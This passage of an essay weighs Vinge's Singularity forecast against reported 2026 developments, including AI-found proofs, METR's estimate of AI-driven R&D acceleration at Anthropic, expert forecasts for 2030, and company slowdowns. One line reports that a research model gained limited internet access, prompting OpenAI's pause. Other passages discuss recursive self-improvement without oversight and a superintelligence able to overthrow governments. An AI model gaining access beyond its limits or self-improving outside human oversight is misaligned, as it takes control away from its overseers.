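Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows only as a power of the table's size. The new proofs establish that for the permanent it must grow faster than any power. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also describes a fast new method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the least total weight that connect all the points in a network. Its three human authors wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that they verified the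 proof, then simplified and clarified it.

*Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) refers to "the newly superhuman AI mathematicians". It is hard to think of a stricter test for mathematics than solving problems that defeated the best people for decades. If the narrow standard applied, Vinge's forecast would have come true in the 22nd year of a 26-year window.

Something similar to the second half of his definition of the Singularity, the loss of human understanding, has also happened here. Aaronson reported that almost no human had understood any of the proofs when the October results came out. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help, and one construction in it struck her as "some alien craziness".

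In the 1997 interview, which More quotes, Vinge illustrated the kind of incomprehension he meant. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, somebody could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Mathematicians in 2026 are in Twain's position, although Aaronson expects them to need years to work the ideas out for themselves.

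Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check a finished proof using software such as Lean, and most sciences have no equivalent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that the week of the November proofs was much as he would have imagined the start of an AI singularity. He hoped that it would "merely" be one for "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems". By the general standard, a singularity limited to mathematics would not be the one Vinge described.

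### Is AI improving itself?

The most direct evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been gaining capability about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it could be read in more than one way.

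Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI deserves 80% of the credit for that acceleration. Research needs both labour to produce ideas and computing to test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone therefore raises progress by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Allowing for the extra computing brings AI's share below half, though one could argue that AI also deserves credit for prompting the purchase. The correction still matters for Vinge's forecast because a process that needs ever more chips is easier to slow than one that needs only ideas.

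Other measurements point to an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before they receive further training. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the figures may reflect programming ability more than general intelligence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI.

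A doubled pace is still far from what Vinge called "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), treats self-improvement without human oversight as something AI companies must avoid, not something that has happened. Current models also do not match people at everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) argues that they lack basic abilities to learn on the job, and that it is "totally wrong" to suppose GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

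By the general standard, the event had not happened by December 2026 as far as outsiders can tell, but the strongest models are not public. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), identified three unreleased models in data that Anthropic published on December 4. The latest, from November, scored well above the company's best released model.

### Will it happen by 2030?

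Several people who follow AI closely now expect something like Vinge's event inside his window. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the odds of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put them at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

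These forecasts are less independent than they look. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects a series of revised dates that followed METR's report. If the report overstates the acceleration, many of those dates are too early for the same reason.

The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, names Vinge as one of those who popularised the idea and says that superhuman AI, as people traditionally say of fusion power, is "20 years away". This is Platt's old complaint, but it does not apply to Vinge, who never moved his date. If Quiggin's figure is literal, the event will come in about 2046 and Vinge will be wrong. If Patel is right, it will come just within the upper limit of 2030 that Vinge set 37 years earlier.

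### Hardware and the easier road

Vinge's reason for the date has held up less well than the date itself. He relied on the steady growth of computer hardware, and still did in 2005. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he described the Singularity as the scenario in which exponential growth continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". Kaplan wrote that the recent growth in what models can do has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer.

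To find out where the better methods came from, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's published designs and each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were much smaller than the leading companies' training runs, so the ratio may differ at full scale. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* likewise links a near-doubling in the pace of progress from April 2024 to new kinds of training, with reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

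Hardware mattered too. A 2010 computer that performed a million billion calculations per second would need more than 3,000 years for 10^26 operations, and more than 300 years for a tenth of that. Better methods explain much of the recent progress, but researchers could try them only because chips had improved for decades. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Vinge was right that better hardware was necessary, but he underestimated what else would be needed.

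Vinge was more clearly wrong, at least so far, in expecting intelligence amplification to be easier than building a pure AI. He reasoned that people building a pure AI would have to begin by "figuring out first what we really are". The companies that now lead the field instead train models to predict enormous amounts of text, and the abilities emerge from the training without anyone first having to explain the mind.

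Amplification does exist. Moshkovitz used an AI to make sense of an AI's proof, and the spanning-tree paper came from the kind of human–computer team that Vinge proposed for chess tournaments. But in that team the machine supplied the main ideas. Vinge also thought that the internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. Its largest contribution so far may be the text that people train AI on.

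### Jobs, ideas and other symptoms

Vinge wrote that as the Singularity approached, people should see automation take over "higher and higher level jobs", an ever smaller elite do the productive work, and predictions of true technological unemployment finally come true. AI now does some very high-level work in mathematics, but Patel's view that current models cannot automate all white-collar work counts against a general loss of office jobs so far. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, finds it somewhat more plausible that AI will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but he adds that nobody can tell for sure.

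Automation has not moved from lower jobs to higher ones, the order Vinge's phrase suggests. AI proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026, while Patel reports that Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed only by 2027.

Vinge did better in predicting that ideas would spread so fast that even radical ones would soon be commonplace. When Aaronson told his nine-year-old son about the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the boy was not surprised. Five days after the proof, Aaronson wrote that it already felt like last week's news. These anecdotes come from one household, but it includes two complexity theorists, so one would expect the news to make more of an impression there than in most homes.

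Vinge also expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press "for a while yet", until hardware caught up with the brain. The critics have lasted longer than that. Aaronson complains that claimed refutations of the new proofs go viral on social media, even when the proofs come with Lean certificates.

### Can anyone stop it?

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In the 1997 interview that More quotes, he said that a crash government programme to speed things up would probably not help.

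In 2026 the leading companies slowed down a little. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it sets out what AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own, including delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan replied that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures.

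Vinge did not foresee companies asking to be slowed down. But he claimed that competition would defeat restraint in the end, and pauses of a few weeks hardly test that claim. The redactions in METR's assessment fit his argument, because Anthropic said they were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic may have been acting from prudence as much as rivalry, but it still assumed that other developers were racing too. A binding agreement between rival states that held for years would be real evidence against Vinge, but no such agreement exists yet.

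### Why the novel's date cannot be scored

Vinge chose the date of the disappearance in *Marooned in Realtime*, some time after about 2210, for his plot, so it cannot be right or wrong in the way the 2005–2030 window can. Even read as a forecast, the date depends on the novel's conditions, a world war in 1997 followed by half a century in which a government forbids research. Neither happened, so nothing AI does in this century or the next can confirm or refute the date.

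The afterword's prediction is also conditional. Vinge told his readers that they would live through the Singularity if there was no general war, and none has broken out since 1986. A reader who was 20 when the book came out is now 60, so the afterword could still prove right even if the Singularity doesn't happen between 2005 and 2030.
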